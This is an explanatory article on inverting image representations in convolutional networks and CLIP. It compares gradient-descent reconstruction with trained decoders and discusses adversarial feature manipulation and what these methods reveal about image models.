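# Inverting image representations: reconstruction methods, invertible networks and what they show about image models

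## What it means to invert an image representation

An image representation is a list of numbers that a computer vision model computes from a picture. Inverting a representation means looking for a picture, or all the pictures, that the model would turn into those numbers. Researchers do this mostly to find out how much information about an image a model retains. The same techniques matter for privacy, because someone who has only the numbers may be able to reconstruct the photograph, and for security, because they reveal images that a model confuses.

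### Layers, features and pre-images

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks. Such a network is a chain of simple steps called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) describe the usual components in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each patch responds to each filter. A rectifier then sets negative results to zero. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block, typically two by two. Fully connected layers, in which every unit uses the previous layer's entire output, come towards the end. The last of them gives one score per class (the logits), and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

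The representation at a layer, also called the features or the code, is the set of numbers that the layer outputs. A pre-image of a code is any image that produces it, and the pre-image set contains all such images. An invariance is a change to an image that leaves its code unchanged. For example, max pooling reduces a block holding 1, 3, 7 and 2 to 7, whatever order the four values are in. If each layer takes input only from the layer before it, two images that share a code at one layer also share one at every later layer, so the set of images that share a code with a given image can grow with depth but never shrink.

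A function is injective if no two inputs share an output, and bijective if every possible output has exactly one input. An injective representation loses no information, so in principle one can invert it exactly. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in many inversion studies, cannot be injective from input to logits. In the version most often inverted, the input is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and the last layer has 1,000 numbers. At 8 bits per input number and 32 per output number, there are 2 to the power of 1,236,696 possible images and at most 2 to the power of 32,000 possible outputs, so most images must share their output with a vast number of others.

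But nearly all of those images look like television static, and the count doesn't show whether any two photographs share a code. To choose among pre-images, inversion methods therefore need a natural-image prior, which is an assumption about which images are likely. "Natural" here means roughly "like something a camera would record". A researcher can write the prior by hand, for instance as a rule that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, or let a model learn it from photographs.

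### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and its code is their sum, 10. The pre-image set contains (0,10), (3,7), (5,5) and, if pixel values are unrestricted, (−40,50). The code is invariant to adding any amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other. Now suppose that only two natural images have this sum, (2,8) and (8,2), and that they are equally likely. The image returned by inversion depends on the method.

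One option is to train a second network, a decoder, to predict the image from the code by minimizing squared pixel error. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, show that the ideal decoder of this kind returns the expected pre-image, which is the average of all natural images that share the code, weighted by how likely each is. Here that average is (5,5), which is neither of the natural images but still has the lowest expected error. Its squared error is 9 + 9 = 18 whichever image was the original, while always answering (2,8) has an error of 0 half the time and 36 + 36 = 72 the other half, or 36 on average. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, had already noted that in inverse problems the average of several correct answers need not itself be correct. In this example (5,5) has the right sum, so it is still a pre-image of the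 code. If the code were the product of the pixels, (2,8) and (8,2) would share the code 16 and their average would have the code 25, so the expected pre-image would not be a pre-image.

Another option is gradient descent on the image, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) use in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image's code is close to the target. With the sum as code, each step moves both pixels by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A start at (0,0) ends at (5,5), and a start at (1,3) ends at (4,6). With a smoothness penalty added, a hand-written prior against differences between neighbouring pixels, every start leads to (5,5), the only image with the right sum and equal pixels. The decoder also returns (5,5), but it does so by averaging two likely images. If (2,8) were the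 only natural image with that sum, the decoder would return it, while gradient descent with the penalty would still lead to (5,5).

A sampler draws from the natural images that share the code, in proportion to how likely they are, so it returns (2,8) or (8,2). Both look natural, but the sampler returns the wrong one half the time, so its average squared pixel error is 36, twice that of the grey compromise.

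The error of a reconstruction depends on whether a study measures it in feature space, as the distance between the codes of the reconstruction and the original, or in image space, as the distance between their pixels. If the original was (2,8), the reconstructions (5,5) and (−40,50) both have zero feature-space error, but their image-space errors are about 4.2 and 59. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise and report feature-space error, while Dosovitskiy and Brox minimise and report image-space error, so their percentages measure different things.

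### Present, recoverable, used

Discussions of inversion can easily confuse three claims that are distinct in the example. The first is that information is *present* in a code, meaning that the code alone determines it, regardless of which images are likely. The code 10 determines the sum of the pixels but not which pixel is brighter.

Information is *recoverable with a prior* if the code and an assumption about which images are likely together determine it, but the code alone does not. The difference of 6 between the two pixels is recoverable in this sense because both natural images have it, although the number 10 does not determine it. If the natural images had been (4,6) and (6,4), the same code would have led to a difference of 2. The same is true of real features. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed several kinds of features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained decoders to reconstruct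 the colour images. The decoders often gave grass, trees, sea and sky the right colours, although the features contained no colour information. Some areas, including people, stayed grey, and the decoders occasionally produced the wrong colour.

A classifier may not use all the information in a representation. Suppose a code stores the sum and difference (left minus right) of two pixels, so that (2,8) becomes (10,−6). This code is bijective, so anyone can recover the image exactly without a prior. But a classifier that answers "bright" whenever the sum exceeds 7 ignores the difference. A reconstruction, however sharp, therefore cannot show that a classifier uses what the picture contains. Testing that requires changing the information and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

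Adversaries also use such changes to fool classifiers. Suppose the true class of a two-pixel image is the side with the brighter pixel, and a poor classifier uses only the sum of the pixel values, outputting "right" for sums up to 10 and "left" for higher sums. It classifies (2,8) correctly. Changing the image to (2.01,8) flips the output to "left", though the right pixel is still much brighter. This is a perturbation-based adversarial example, in which the model's output changes but the true class does not. Changing (2,8) to (8,2) instead leaves the output at "right", though the true class is now "left". This is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the true class changes but the model's output or features do not. The first kind of failure comes from too much sensitivity and the second from too little, and one classifier can have both.

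### From small networks to image descriptors

Inversion is older than the networks it is now mostly applied to. Training by back-propagation calculates how the output error changes with each of a network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) held the weights fixed and applied the same calculation to the inputs. He demonstrated this on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turned text into speech sounds, by running it backwards to try to spell words from their pronunciation. Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the same algorithm independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets* and noted that its result is not unique and depends on the starting point.

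Later work tried to deal with the non-uniqueness. Rossen, in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, computed an inverse directly for networks with one hidden layer by undoing each step in turn. The calculation also yields directions in input space along which the output stays constant, so adding any combination of them to one pre-image gives another. For example, if the output is the sum of two pixels, the direction is (1,−1). Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, let the user specify which of the infinitely many inversions to find, such as the one nearest a chosen reference point. One network they used to compare algorithms had only six inputs, two hidden units and one output. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the early methods had no natural-image prior.

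Work on inverting representations of photographs began with hand-designed descriptors, the formulas engineers used before learned features replaced them. The two most relevant here are SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which both summarise local edge directions. As Mahendran and Vedaldi describe, each formula first computes the gradient at every pixel, which is the direction and steepness of the change in brightness. It sorts the gradients by direction, into 8 bins for SIFT and 18 for HOG, and adds them up over small square cells. It then groups the cells into blocks, rescales each block to a standard size and caps large values. Taking gradients discards absolute brightness, binning them into cells blurs their exact position, and rescaling removes the exact strength of the edges.

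Local descriptors retain a surprising amount of information about an image. In 2011 Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, rebuilt photographs from only SIFT descriptors and the position and shape of the regions they described. For each region they looked up the most similar descriptor in a database, took the matching image patch and warped it into place. They pasted the patches from largest to smallest, blended the seams and filled the remaining gaps by smooth interpolation. The database, 1,491 holiday snapshots with about 6.8 million descriptors, acted as the prior. Famous buildings were easy to recognise. Cars were visible but their make was not, and people took some effort to make out. Because of the prior, a black-and-white picture came back in colour, and the dominant colour varied between reconstructions.

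Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, did the same for HOG without looking up patches. They learned about a thousand paired building blocks, each an image fragment with its HOG counterpart. To invert a descriptor, the method finds a small set of HOG blocks that add up to it and then combines the matching image fragments with the same weights. A plain regression gave blurred pictures, and the explanation offered in *HOGgles* is the two-pixel average on a larger scale: HOG tolerates small shifts, so the regression reports the mean over all the shifted images. The paired blocks gave pictures that people could read more easily. Online workers who had to name the object, out of twenty categories, were right 38% of the time with these inversions and 19% with the standard diagram of HOG features. Guessing would give 5%. (How HOG inversions compare numerically with those of later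 methods is a matter for the discussion of trained decoders.)

Vondrick and colleagues inverted HOG features to explain why object detectors make mistakes. One detector had marked a patch of sea water as a car, with a high score, and the patch did look like a car when reconstructed from its HOG features. They concluded that the features were to blame for many such false alarms, and that a better learning algorithm or more data would be unlikely to help. This follows if the water's features are nearly identical to those of a real car, since no later stage could tell the two apart. A car-like reconstruction is somewhat weaker evidence than such a match, because the learned fragments used to build it add image content of their own and can make vague features look familiar. Still, the categories that people found easy to name from the inversions were largely the ones on which the best detectors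 did well, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

Deliberately altered images can cause far more extreme confusions than the unaltered sea water did. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite Tatu and colleagues, who could make any two images nearly identical in SIFT space by adding adversarial noise, and Szegedy and colleagues, who changed a convolutional network's predicted class with noise too faint to see. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconcile these results with the good reconstructions by arguing that both need finely structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A code can therefore be highly ambiguous over all possible images but much less so over photographs.

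### The belief that inversion was meant to test

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a common hypothesis that deep networks' representations collapse irrelevant differences between images, such as lighting or viewpoint, and so should not be uniquely invertible. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) write in *i-RevNet* that a stronger version is widely believed, in which deep convolutional networks succeed because they progressively discard variability irrelevant to the task. The information bottleneck theory, which they trace to Tishby and Zaslavsky, turns this into a principle that the best representation carries as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the desired output.

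If the belief is right, reconstructions from deeper layers should lose colour, lighting and exact position while keeping whatever identifies the class. Inversion is an imperfect test of this, because a poor reconstruction may only reflect a weak method, and a good one may owe its detail to the prior, as the green grass did. In *HOGgles*, the fast method missed fine detail that a greedy algorithm recovered after a few days of computing, by drawing random triangles and keeping each one only if it improved the reconstruction. The detail was therefore probably in the descriptor all along. Even firm proof that AlexNet discards detail would not show that a classifier has to. Jacobsen and colleagues built one that discards nothing before its final stage and classifies about as well as ordinary networks.

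## Reconstruction by gradient descent on the image

To find out what a deep network discards, Mahendran and Vedaldi search for images whose code matches that of a given photograph. The search uses only the code, the network that computed it and a hand-written natural-image prior, without the photograph's activations in the layers between the image and the code. DeConvNet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, copies the position of the maximum in each pooling block from those layers, so some of the geometry in its pictures comes from outside the features under study.

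### The objective

The method looks for the image x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ R(x) + λ₂ TV(x)

Φ is the function from image to code at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ is the code to invert. The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's code and the target, divided by the squared length of the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a candidate whose code is all zeros, whatever the layer's usual range of values. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector. The search adjusts an image of length about 1, and multiplying by σ scales it to the range of values the first layers were trained on.

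The other two terms are the natural-image prior. R(x), the alpha-norm penalty, takes each pixel's deviation from the mean, raises its size to the power α = 6 and adds up the results. Doubling a deviation multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term hardly affects moderate values but keeps extreme ones in check. TV(x), the total-variation penalty, adds up differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ [(right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²]^(β/2)

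The sum runs over every pixel in each colour channel. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count relative to a good match.

The search starts from random noise and descends the gradient of E with momentum. Each new step is 0.9 times the previous step, minus the gradient times a learning rate. Where the gradient keeps the same direction, the steps grow to as much as ten times the size they would have without momentum, and where it keeps reversing, they largely cancel. After a few hundred iterations the learning rate drops tenfold, and the search continues until the image settles. Because the network is non-linear, E can have many local minima, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

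Gradient descent on the image requires only the derivatives of the representation. To compute these for SIFT and HOG, Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote both as small convolutional networks, numerically indistinguishable from the standard software. They then inverted these hand-designed features and learned features by the same procedure.

### Spikes and blur

The exponent β in the total-variation penalty matters because AlexNet subsamples the image, partly through max pooling. The code therefore constrains the image mainly at scattered points, and the penalty determines the pixel values between them.

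If a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 10 and β = 1, the penalty is 10 whether the row rises in a single jump or in ten steps of 1, so it does not discourage sharp edges. In two dimensions it even favours them, provided that they are short. If the code forces one pixel in a black image to have the value 1, the penalty is about 3.41 when its neighbours stay black and about 4.70 when the four nearest ones are raised to 0.25. The penalty is therefore lowest for a lone bright dot, and reconstructions with β = 1 do show such spikes at the sampled points.

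With β = 2 the order reverses. The single jump from 0 to 10 now has a penalty of 100, and the ten small steps have a total penalty of 10. The penalty is 4 for the lone dot and 3 for the dot with grey neighbours. The spikes disappear, but real edges in the photograph are now heavily penalized too, so the picture looks washed out. Exponents below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi note that such exponents make the spikes worse, and they settled on β = 2.

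### AlexNet, layer by layer

In their main experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's codes for 100 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The network had been trained on 1.2 million other ImageNet pictures. They counted every convolution, rectifier, pooling, normalisation and fully connected step as a separate layer, which gave 20 layers.

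They reported feature-space error as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two of the 100 photographs. An error of 20% means the reconstruction's code is one fifth as far from the target as another photograph's code typically is. They chose the smoothness weight partly by eye, using 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. With these settings, the error exceeded 20% at only four layers. The table gives four of the twenty layers, with code sizes calculated from AlexNet's standard layout.

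| Layer | Numbers in the code | Feature-space error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 290,400 | 10.0% | almost the original |
| Fifth convolution | 43,264 | 25.7% | faithful but fuzzy |
| Second fully connected | 4,096 | 17.1% | similar parts, rearranged |
| Last (class scores) | 1,000 | 8.5% | a few recognisable elements |

These results only partly support the belief that deep networks throw away everything irrelevant to the class. Exact geometry does go, but gradually, and most of it survives until the fully connected layers. Even the 1,000 class scores retain something of the individual picture. One test image was an abstract pattern that belonged to no ImageNet class, and its distinctive features still showed in the reconstructions from every layer. (Trained decoders, with their learned prior, also recover colours from deep layers that this method loses.)

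Starting the search from different noise gives different reconstructions of the same code, and the differences between them indicate what information the layer discards. In reconstructions of a flamingo from the last layers, copies of the bird or its parts appeared at various positions and sizes. Reconstructions from shallower layers showed only smaller deformations.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of a code. When they kept only the central 5 by 5 block of positions in a layer, the smoothness penalty left the rest of the image blank, so the picture showed which region those features described. In some layers this region was clearly smaller than the area the network's wiring would allow. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that work independently for the first several layers, and they inverted each group separately. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly broad areas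 of colour and those from the other mostly fine detail in brightness, a division that emerged in training without being designed.

### A close match and a poor picture

The error is lowest at the last layer, where the picture is least faithful, because far fewer numbers constrain the image there. At the first layer, 290,400 numbers constrain 154,587 pixel values, so an image that matches the code well has little room to differ from the original. The last layer has only 1,000 numbers, and a vast number of images can match them. A low error there means that the search found an image whose code is close to the original's, but a flamingo in the wrong place would barely raise the error if the layer's output hardly depends on where the flamingo is.

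This was deliberate. In a longer follow-up study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) explain that they want an image that differs from the original but has the same code, because the differences reveal the invariances. Comparing pixels would penalise those differences.

A stronger smoothness penalty can make the reconstruction look more natural while making its features match less accurately. At AlexNet's last layer, reducing the penalty's weight from 50 to 0.5 lowered the average matching error from 8.5% to 5.3%. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that with a much weaker penalty, the features still match very accurately but the image barely resembles a natural one. They call such images non-natural confounders. Much of what makes a deep reconstruction look like a photograph therefore comes from the penalty.

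The 2016 study revised the method and checked it more thoroughly. It added a hard limit on pixel values and a small random shift of the image at each iteration, which gives crisper results by offsetting the network's subsampling. It also covered two later networks, VGG-M and the much deeper VGG-VD-16. To check whether differences between reconstructions reflect the representation or searches that got stuck, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from 24 different starts for each of 24 photographs. The final errors were nearly the same from every start, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest penalty. This exception matters because they used that penalty for the deepest layers, where reconstructions vary most.

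For those layers, they instead check whether the network assigns the reconstruction to the same class as the original. With a suitable penalty, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases, including for pictures that looked very odd. The reconstructions changed the number, position and size of the objects, but the predicted class usually stayed the same, so the classifier can't have depended heavily on those properties.

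Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research compared reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one and a strong one, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some penalty at every layer tested, and a strong one for the very deep layers. However, the test measured only readability, and a more readable picture is not necessarily closer to the original.

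In reconstructions from VGG-VD-16's second fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. Some deep reconstructions had large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks rather than to the penalty, since the penalty applies equally to all colour channels. They conclude that the deepest layers treat the original and a collection of scrambled parts as equivalent.

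### The same objective, started from another photograph

An adversary can make good use of this freedom. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a photograph, the source, instead of noise. They then search for an image whose code is as close as possible to that of an unrelated photograph, the guide. In place of a smoothness penalty they use a hard limit, usually 10 on the 0–255 scale, on how far any pixel value may move from the source:

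minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(guide)‖² subject to |x − source| < 10 at every pixel

The resulting image looks like the source image to a person, but its features resemble those of the guide image. Sabour and colleagues call it a feature adversary. Earlier attacks only had to produce a wrong label, which is less restrictive because the image's features can fall anywhere in the large region of feature space that a class covers.

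They tried 100 random pairs on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, matching the second fully connected layer. The network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the objective did not include classes. On several other networks the figure was between 97% and 100%. The attack carried over only partly to other networks. On average, a second network misclassified 54% of the images made for the first, usually with a label other than the guide's.

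The altered images closely matched their guides in feature space. In a larger test with over 20,000 pairs, the altered image's nearest neighbour there was often its guide. At the limit of 10, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the codes of these images look abnormal. They fitted a simple statistical model to the codes of natural images similar to each guide, then compared how well it described the altered image and other natural images nearby. The altered image fitted well. A second test, comparing the directions from each code to its neighbours, gave the same result.

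A feature adversary is a perturbation-based adversarial example relative to its source image. It also has nearly the same features as the guide image, although the two images have different true classes. The same image therefore shows that the model is too sensitive to a small perturbation of the source and not sensitive enough to the differences between the adversary and the guide.

### Is such noise too unlikely to matter?

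In response to older results, Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that such confusions can coexist with good reconstructions because the confusions need high-frequency noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. One of those results is narrower than their summary of it. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) morphed one image until it shared the features of another while keeping its own appearance. They did this for HOG, not SIFT, and it worked when the patches that the descriptor summarises barely overlapped, but less well as the overlap grew. This is probably because overlapping patches measure the same pixels more than once, which leaves less room to change those pixels without changing the features.

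The reply is a plausible explanation of why inversion works on ordinary photographs. A prior can steer the reconstruction away from images that share the code but are full of such noise. But Mahendran and Vedaldi did not measure how unlikely the noise is.

The reply is much weaker as reassurance. An attacker constructs the noise, so its rarity in nature offers no protection. Sabour and colleagues found suitable noise for almost every pair they tried. The noise is also unusual only in the pixels. If the altered image's code resembles an ordinary photograph's, a later stage that receives only the code has little basis for rejecting the image.

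Sabour and colleagues applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method to their adversarial images. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, and those from the higher layers looked like the guide. Someone who had only the deep code would therefore reconstruct the wrong image, and the natural-image prior would make the mistake more convincing. Recovery with a prior assumes that nobody has tampered with the input.

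High-frequency noise cannot explain every confusion. The images with flamingos in several places came from searches with a strong smoothness penalty, which suppresses such noise. These images are also unlikely in nature, but they still show flamingos, so they are a milder problem than a feature adversary.

Mahendran and Vedaldi call the inconsistency "easily resolved" in the first paper, but in the second, from 2016, they write only that it may be resolved this way. They add that making representations more regular might avoid the problem, and later work on matching the features of adversarially trained networks supports this idea.

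The weakness extends beyond old classifiers. CLIP, a widely used model that learns from pictures and their captions, turns each picture into an embedding, a code of 512 to 1,024 numbers depending on the version. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) studied a 768-number version and found that the embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings separate substantially along their main directions of variation, without any training to tell them apart. To find out which image properties these directions reflect, Asperti used gradients to alter AI-generated paintings so that their embeddings moved along the first direction.

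In four examples the embedding moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two main directions, on a plot where the paintings' starting coordinates ranged from −0.45 to 0.03. No pixel value changed by more than 5% of its range, a limit similar to Sabour and colleagues', and the changes were almost invisible. Asperti also penalised the total variation of the change, so the effect does not seem to need the roughest possible noise. This experiment shifts one or two coordinates of an embedding and does not reconstruct a picture from all 768, so it shows how sensitive those coordinates are but not how much of a painting one could recover from the embedding.

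### Two recent challenges to the usual question

Gradient-descent inversion is normally used to find images that produce a given code. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) instead study which codes can be used to recover a given image. They propose that a set of features represents an image if a chosen recovery procedure returns that image from it, whether or not the image produced those features. They use feature inversion in Mahendran and Vedaldi's sense as the recovery procedure. For images, they could add a Deep Image Prior, which uses the structure of an untrained network to suppress high-frequency artefacts.

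Onoo and colleagues added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet pictures and inverted the result. In the lower layers of VGG19, another VGG network, they could distort the features until their correlation with the originals fell to 0.3 and still recover pictures whose pixels correlated above 0.9 with the originals. They explain this by redundancy. When a layer has many more numbers than it takes to describe an image, the features of real images occupy a thin sheet within a much larger space. Random noise mostly pushes the features off the sheet, and inversion brings them back to roughly the same place. A feature adversary instead moves them along the sheet to the features of another photograph. A network can therefore be robust to random noise in its features and still be extremely sensitive to chosen noise in the pixels.

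The definition equates representation with what someone can recover, so what counts as represented depends on the recovery procedure as well as the network. Onoo and colleagues report that their findings also hold without the Deep Image Prior. But in their tests they could not recover images of pure random noise from any layer within the required accuracy, and a prior against high-frequency detail would make such images harder to recover. The definition also doesn't address whether the classifier uses the recovered information.

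A second challenge comes from Shu (2026), an independent researcher, who argues in the preprint *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that the search's starting noise, penalty and path determine which of the many matching images it finds. In one of Shu's examples, three random starts matched the target features about equally well, but all three images corresponded only weakly to the picture the features came from. Mahendran and Vedaldi set out to study this ambiguity, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know what a feature picked out in one particular picture.

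Shu's alternative runs the original picture through the network and records how each layer responds to small changes around that picture. It then works backwards from the selected features in a single pass, using correction formulas fitted beforehand on other images. This removes the search and its dependence on random starts. But because the method uses the original picture, its output cannot show what an outsider could recover from the code alone, and Shu does not present it as reconstruction from a compressed code.

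Shu also does not take the resulting images as proof that the network relies on what they show. In a separate experiment, Shu intervened directly on the groups of features that appeared to favour the predicted class. This reduced the network's margin for its prediction more than intervening on comparable random groups did, in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size.

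## Reconstruction by a trained decoder

Gradient descent on the image requires a new search for every code. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead train a second network, the decoder, to predict photographs from their codes, while the network under study (the encoder) stays fixed. Once trained, the decoder turns any code into a picture in a single pass. This takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with the 6 seconds they cite for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

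Training a decoder requires pairs of images and codes but not the derivatives of the encoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox could therefore also invert local binary patterns (LBP), a hand-designed descriptor that records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it. Small changes to the pixels usually do not change this record, so its derivatives give gradient descent no useful direction. An attacker who can query an encoder but cannot inspect it can also train a decoder this way.

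Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet's training images. The decoder for the 1,000 class scores begins with three fully connected layers of 4,096 units. It rearranges the third layer's outputs into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Five up-convolutional layers then enlarge the grid to a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Each layer doubles the width and height by turning every value into a two-by-two block, with the value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and then runs small filters over the result to fill the gaps.

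### Why the best prediction is an average

The decoder f minimises the squared pixel error, averaged over the training images:

average of ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

Take one particular code, and let m be its expected pre-image, the weighted average of the natural images that share it. If the decoder answers with some picture a, the error splits into two parts:

E‖x − a‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − a‖²

E is the average over the natural images with that code. There is no cross term because the deviations from m average to zero. The decoder affects only the last term, which is zero when a = m. In the two-pixel example, where (2,8) and (8,2) share a code, the error is 18 + 0 = 18 for the answer (5,5) and 18 + 18 = 36 for the answer (2,8).

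The first part is the spread of the natural images that share the code. No decoder can reduce it, and it appears as blur in the picture. Suppose a code leaves four neighbouring positions equally likely for the edge between a black area and a white one. The average image then brightens from black to white in steps of 25%, and the width of this ramp corresponds to the uncertainty about the edge. An object that is equally likely to be red or green comes out in a dull mixture of the two.

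A real decoder only approximates m, because it has limited capacity and is trained on a limited number of photographs, so its blur gives an upper limit on how much of the image the features leave undetermined. When Dosovitskiy and Brox later added more convolutional layers to a decoder, its error fell from 51% to 46% for the same AlexNet layer and the same kind of loss.

These percentages are image-space errors relative to the average distance between two test photographs. Choosing a photograph at random would give an error of 100% on average. Always outputting the average photograph would give about 71%, because the squared distance between two independent images is on average twice the squared distance from an image to the mean, and 1/√2 is about 0.71.

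### HOG inversions under two measures

HOG, a hand-designed descriptor of local edge directions, is the only representation with published reconstruction errors for all three main methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the errors of two methods in feature space, and Dosovitskiy and Brox measured those of all three in image space.

| Method | Feature-space error | Image-space error |
|---|---|---|
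| HOGgles (paired building blocks) | 66% | 61% |
| Gradient descent on the image | 28% | 63% |
| Trained decoder | not reported | 24% |

Gradient descent matches HOG features far better than HOGgles does, but the two methods do equally well in image space. HOG hardly depends on overall brightness, so matching HOG features does very little to recover the brightness, and wrong brightness adds to the error at every pixel. Both methods do only slightly better in image space than the average photograph would. Yet people could often name the object in a HOGgles picture, which they could never do from an average photograph, so pixel error is a poor guide to whether a reconstruction is recognisable.

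The decoder's lead is less surprising because, as Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge, they trained it to minimise image-space error. Part of the lead must also come from the decoder supplying brightness that the descriptor lacks. Their decoders scored 28% on SIFT and 38% on LBP. In one SIFT example, the decoder had to rotate, scale and join roughly 3,000 separate descriptors, and the result was only a little blurry.

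### Colour and position in AlexNet's last layers

The decoders' reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers closely resembled the original images, gradually losing fine detail with depth. Reconstructions became much more blurred from the first fully connected layer (FC6) onwards, but even those from the 1,000 class scores (FC8) had the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi, by contrast, had found that the fully connected layers preserve parts of objects but not their arrangement.

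Dosovitskiy and Brox first described the error at FC6 as roughly twice the error at the last convolutional layer (CONV5). The figures they published a year later show a smaller increase, from 35% to 51%, although the squared error doubles.

| AlexNet layer | Decoder, image space | Gradient descent, image space | Gradient descent, feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 35% | 71% | 19% |
| FC6 | 51% | 80% | 19% |
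| FC7 | 56% | 82% | 16% |
| FC8 (class scores) | 58% | 84% | 9% |

One experiment tested how colour survives, using a photograph of a red apple and green and blue versions made by changing its hue. The decoder reproduced the colour of each from AlexNet's class scores alone. AlexNet's predictions also depended on the colour, so in this case the network used the colour information as well as retaining it.

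They then set the five largest scores to zero before decoding, and the reconstruction remained good. The five largest scores alone contributed little. Most of the information about the picture was therefore in the small scores of classes that AlexNet did not predict. The comparison is uneven, with 995 scores against 5, but it shows that a decoder can rebuild much of a picture without the scores that determine AlexNet's prediction.

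Another experiment tested which properties of a code matter to the decoder. Binarising the code, which keeps the sign of each non-zero value but gives them all the same size, hardly affected reconstructions from FC6 and FC7. These layers have no negative values, so a binarised code records only which of the 4,096 values are active, which takes 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the values to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet's training used the same kind of random deletion in these layers. Deleting the weakest half and binarising the rest did little harm, so the exact sizes seem to matter mainly as a sign of which features are important. Onoo and colleagues later found comparable tolerance to random noise in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained without labels or captions, and in the lower layers of CLIP. They reconstructed the images by gradient descent,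 so the effect does not depend on a trained decoder.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded mixtures of two images' codes. Mixed CONV5 codes gave one picture laid over the other, while mixed FC6 codes gave a smooth morph from one picture to the other. The mixed codes did not come from any photograph, so the smoothness may be partly due to the decoder.

### Why the two methods disagree

According to Dosovitskiy and Brox, colour and position are "completely lost" in Mahendran and Vedaldi's deep reconstructions. Both groups inverted essentially the same network. In their second paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox trace the difference in results to two notions of an inverse. Mahendran and Vedaldi use gradient descent to find an image whose code matches the given one, so that Φ(inverse(code)) ≈ code. Dosovitskiy and Brox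 train a decoder to recover the original image, so that inverse(Φ(image)) ≈ image. The two notions would coincide if the representation were bijective.

This explains why each method does well on its own measure, but not how colour can be missing from one set of pictures if the code contains it. The likely reason is that colour and position have only a small effect on the deep code. Suppose the code of a two-pixel image is the sum of the pixels and one hundredth of their difference. The image (2,8) has the code (10, −0.06). The grey image (5,5) has the code (10, 0), which differs by only 0.6% of the code's length, so even a tiny smoothness penalty will push gradient descent towards it. A decoder trained on examples learns to multiply the second number by 100 and returns (2,8).

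At AlexNet's class scores, gradient descent stops with a feature-space error of about 9%, which is large enough to allow wrong colours and displaced objects. Pixel by pixel, the pictures it finds are further from the originals than the average photograph is. The two results are therefore compatible, because the deep code contains traces of colour and position that have little effect on the error gradient descent minimises but that a decoder can still use. These traces may matter little to the classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi's later study found that the predicted class usually stayed the same despite changes in the position and number of objects.

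### How much the decoder supplies

The good colours may also come from the decoder's training. A decoder trained on a million photographs has learned what scenes usually look like, so it could fill in what the code lacks, as it did when it produced green grass from greyscale features.

The most direct check is to keep the decoder fixed and change the code, as the apple experiment does. A decoder that relied only on its prior would give the apple the same colour in all three reconstructions, and that colour would be unlikely to be blue. The colour must therefore have come through the class scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox's second paper also illustrates that deep layers preserve an object's position. These are a few chosen images, though, and they do not show how much of the colour in an average reconstruction comes from the code.

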